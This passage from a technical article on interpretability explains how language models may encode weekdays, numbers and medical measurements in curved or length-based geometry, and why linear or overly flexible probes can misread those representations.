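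Adding and rotating both give February as two months after December, so correct answers don't show which method the model uses. But most of the model's mistakes (for steps of up to a year) came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as it does in this example. This suggests the model may be adding, since a network that moved around a circle would have no obvious reason to fail there.

The space between the days is also less meaningful than a circle suggests. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the hidden state toward Monday and "very late" moved it toward Wednesday, as if the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test in Llama 3.1 8B with exact clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy"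 produced shifts of similar size. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it along a direction for early and late, outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states that happen to form a ring. When they moved an early layer's hidden state steadily around the ring, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they did this in a late layer.

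*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curved arrangements match distances between the output distributions they produce. According to Gupta and colleagues, that work steered the model near its output, where the mathematical results also imply the closest match. Their findings suggest that the match may not extend to early layers, which would limit how much answers reveal about the geometry of the whole network.

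### Numbers on a helix, and numbers on a line

For numerical variables like lung measurements, the evidence on numbers is more relevant than the evidence on weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models represent whole numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the shape as a generalized helix, which combines a line with four circles:

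$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Here $a$ is the number and $C$ is a fitted matrix. On the circle with $T = 10$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point, so a number's position represents its last digit. The circle with $T = 2$ separates odd from even numbers.

Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 37 + 25, the last-digit circle turns by 7/10 of a full turn and then by another 5/10. It ends 2/10 past a full turn, so the last digit is 2. The circle with $T=100$ turns by 37/100 and then by 25/100, ending at 62/100.

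To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a wrong number, replaced that number's hidden state with a helix reconstruction of the right number's hidden state, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. For comparison, they also built reconstructions from a smooth polynomial and from the principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

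| Problem | Whole hidden state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix is the best reconstruction for addition and subtraction. For the last two problems it does worse than the principal components, so the hidden states must contain something else that the model uses. GPT-J uses different representations of a number for different calculations.

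A triplet grid with a linear fit would probably miss a helix. Kabus and colleagues varied their values in steps of 0.2, so every value ended in an even digit, and a circle separating odd from even would sit at the same point in every question. The other circles would add a pattern that repeats every few steps, and a fitted slope mostly averages over it. (It is unclear whether decimals such as −1.4 have a helix at all, because these experiments used whole numbers.)

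The closest mechanism to a triplet question that researchers have traced is a comparison of two numbers. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the maximum of two numbers. The hidden states for the numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison relies largely on one direction for each number. The network copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two:

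$$h = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ increase with the numbers, but not quite linearly. Twelve neurons then do much of the comparing. Some respond only to particular ranges, such as pairs of small numbers, and later neurons combine their outputs to compare numbers across the whole range.

A linear surrogate fitted to the model's answers would describe this case fairly well. It would have opposite weights on the two numbers, and the network does add up a contribution from each. It would leave out the division into ranges, which makes little difference to the answers. The angle between $v_1$ and $v_2$ would be more misleading, because they are nearly perpendicular even though both encode the size of a number. The perpendicular directions keep the two numbers separate, but they don't imply that the network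 treats them as unrelated quantities.

Hindupur and colleagues showed that changing these directions is enough to change the answer. They don't claim that the directions are necessary, since the model may be able to produce the same answer in other ways. Comparing patients also requires the model to infer missing values and weigh two variables, so that task could involve a different mechanism.

Models do seem to use the curve in other tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model decides where to break a line of text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already has. Hindupur and colleagues cite it as a case in which the model computes with the curved arrangement itself. The model's outputs would show only that line breaks become likely near a certain length. A steep logistic function could fit that pattern well without revealing how the count is arranged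 inside the model.

### Quantities stored as a length

A network can also encode a quantity in the length of a hidden state instead of its direction. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. These networks stored a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.

A linear probe cannot read such a code. Suppose the direction of a two-number hidden state encodes a patient's disease, its length encodes FEV1, and the diseases are spread evenly around a circle. Whatever weights the probe uses, patients on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, so its output has zero correlation with FEV1. Yet the length, $\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$, gives FEV1 exactly.

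A later layer could calculate that length and use a straight boundary to answer triplet questions. The surrogate would then describe the answers correctly, but a researcher using a linear probe would conclude that the network had not stored FEV1. It is not known whether current language models store medical quantities this way.

### Non-linear in which coordinates?

The same representation can look linear or non-linear depending on how a researcher describes the feature. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which might suggest that the model represents the board non-linearly. When researchers instead trained the probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy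 rose to 99%.

The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 for the current player's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

$$\text{color} = m \times t$$

where +1 means black. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has any correlation with their product, so a linear probe with only these two numbers would do no better than chance. The network's representation was simple, but the researchers had started with the wrong question.

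A similar problem can arise with lung measurements. The logarithm of KCO (DLCO per unit of lung volume) is the logarithm of DLCO minus the logarithm of volume. If a network represented the logarithms of DLCO and volume linearly, a linear probe could read the logarithm of KCO perfectly, but not KCO itself.

Some evidence suggests that language models store numbers on a logarithmic scale. Earlier studies disagreed on whether the scale was logarithmic or linear, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both were partly right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. A straight line explains 99% of the variance in the logarithm from 50 to 100, but 82% from 1 to 100. The triplet grid covers 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the average, a range over which a gentle curve could easily look straight.

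Engels and colleagues point out that the circle of weekdays lies in a flat plane, so two linear probes, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, can recover the day exactly. The circle is therefore linear in one sense, and non-linear only in that it needs two directions instead of one.

### Probes flexible enough to find anything

A more flexible probe may capture curved representations, but Sutter and colleagues warned in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible map can find almost any structure in a network.

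If 1,000 prompts produce 1,000 different hidden states, then for any 1,000 numbers, some function maps the hidden states to them. A researcher could choose values for FEV1 and DLCO that correlate at 0.72 and fit a function that recovers them from the hidden states of a network with random weights. Linear probes have the same problem, but with fewer prompts. A hidden state in gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 numbers, so a linear probe with a constant term can usually fit any values for up to 2,881 prompts.

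Testing the probe on new prompts guards against this kind of memorization, but a probe can also learn an association from its training labels. Suppose the prompts mention only FEV1 and the network has stored nothing about DLCO. A researcher trains a probe for DLCO using the true values from patients whose two tests correlate at 0.34. With both tests in standard deviations, the best probe will multiply the network's FEV1 value by 0.34, and it will predict DLCO in new patients as well as FEV1 allows. The researcher could then mistake a correlation in the patient data for something the network had learned. If the relation among patients were curved, a flexible probe would learn the curve from the labels too. Using the model's own estimates of DLCO as labels would avoid this, though the probe would then depend on the answers it was supposed to check.

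Several of the studies on numbers included safeguards against overly flexible fits. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a random order and found that it had no causal effect on the model's answers, so a helix isn't so flexible that it fits any data. Interventions can also be too flexible. Hindupur and colleagues found some of their directions by searching for ones that changed the answer, and they acknowledge that such a search can find shortcuts.

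As a harder test, Feucht and colleagues trained their probes only on sums such as "6+8=" and then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to the intended targets, which is hard to explain if the probes had only fitted their training data. But the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold, and suggest that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.
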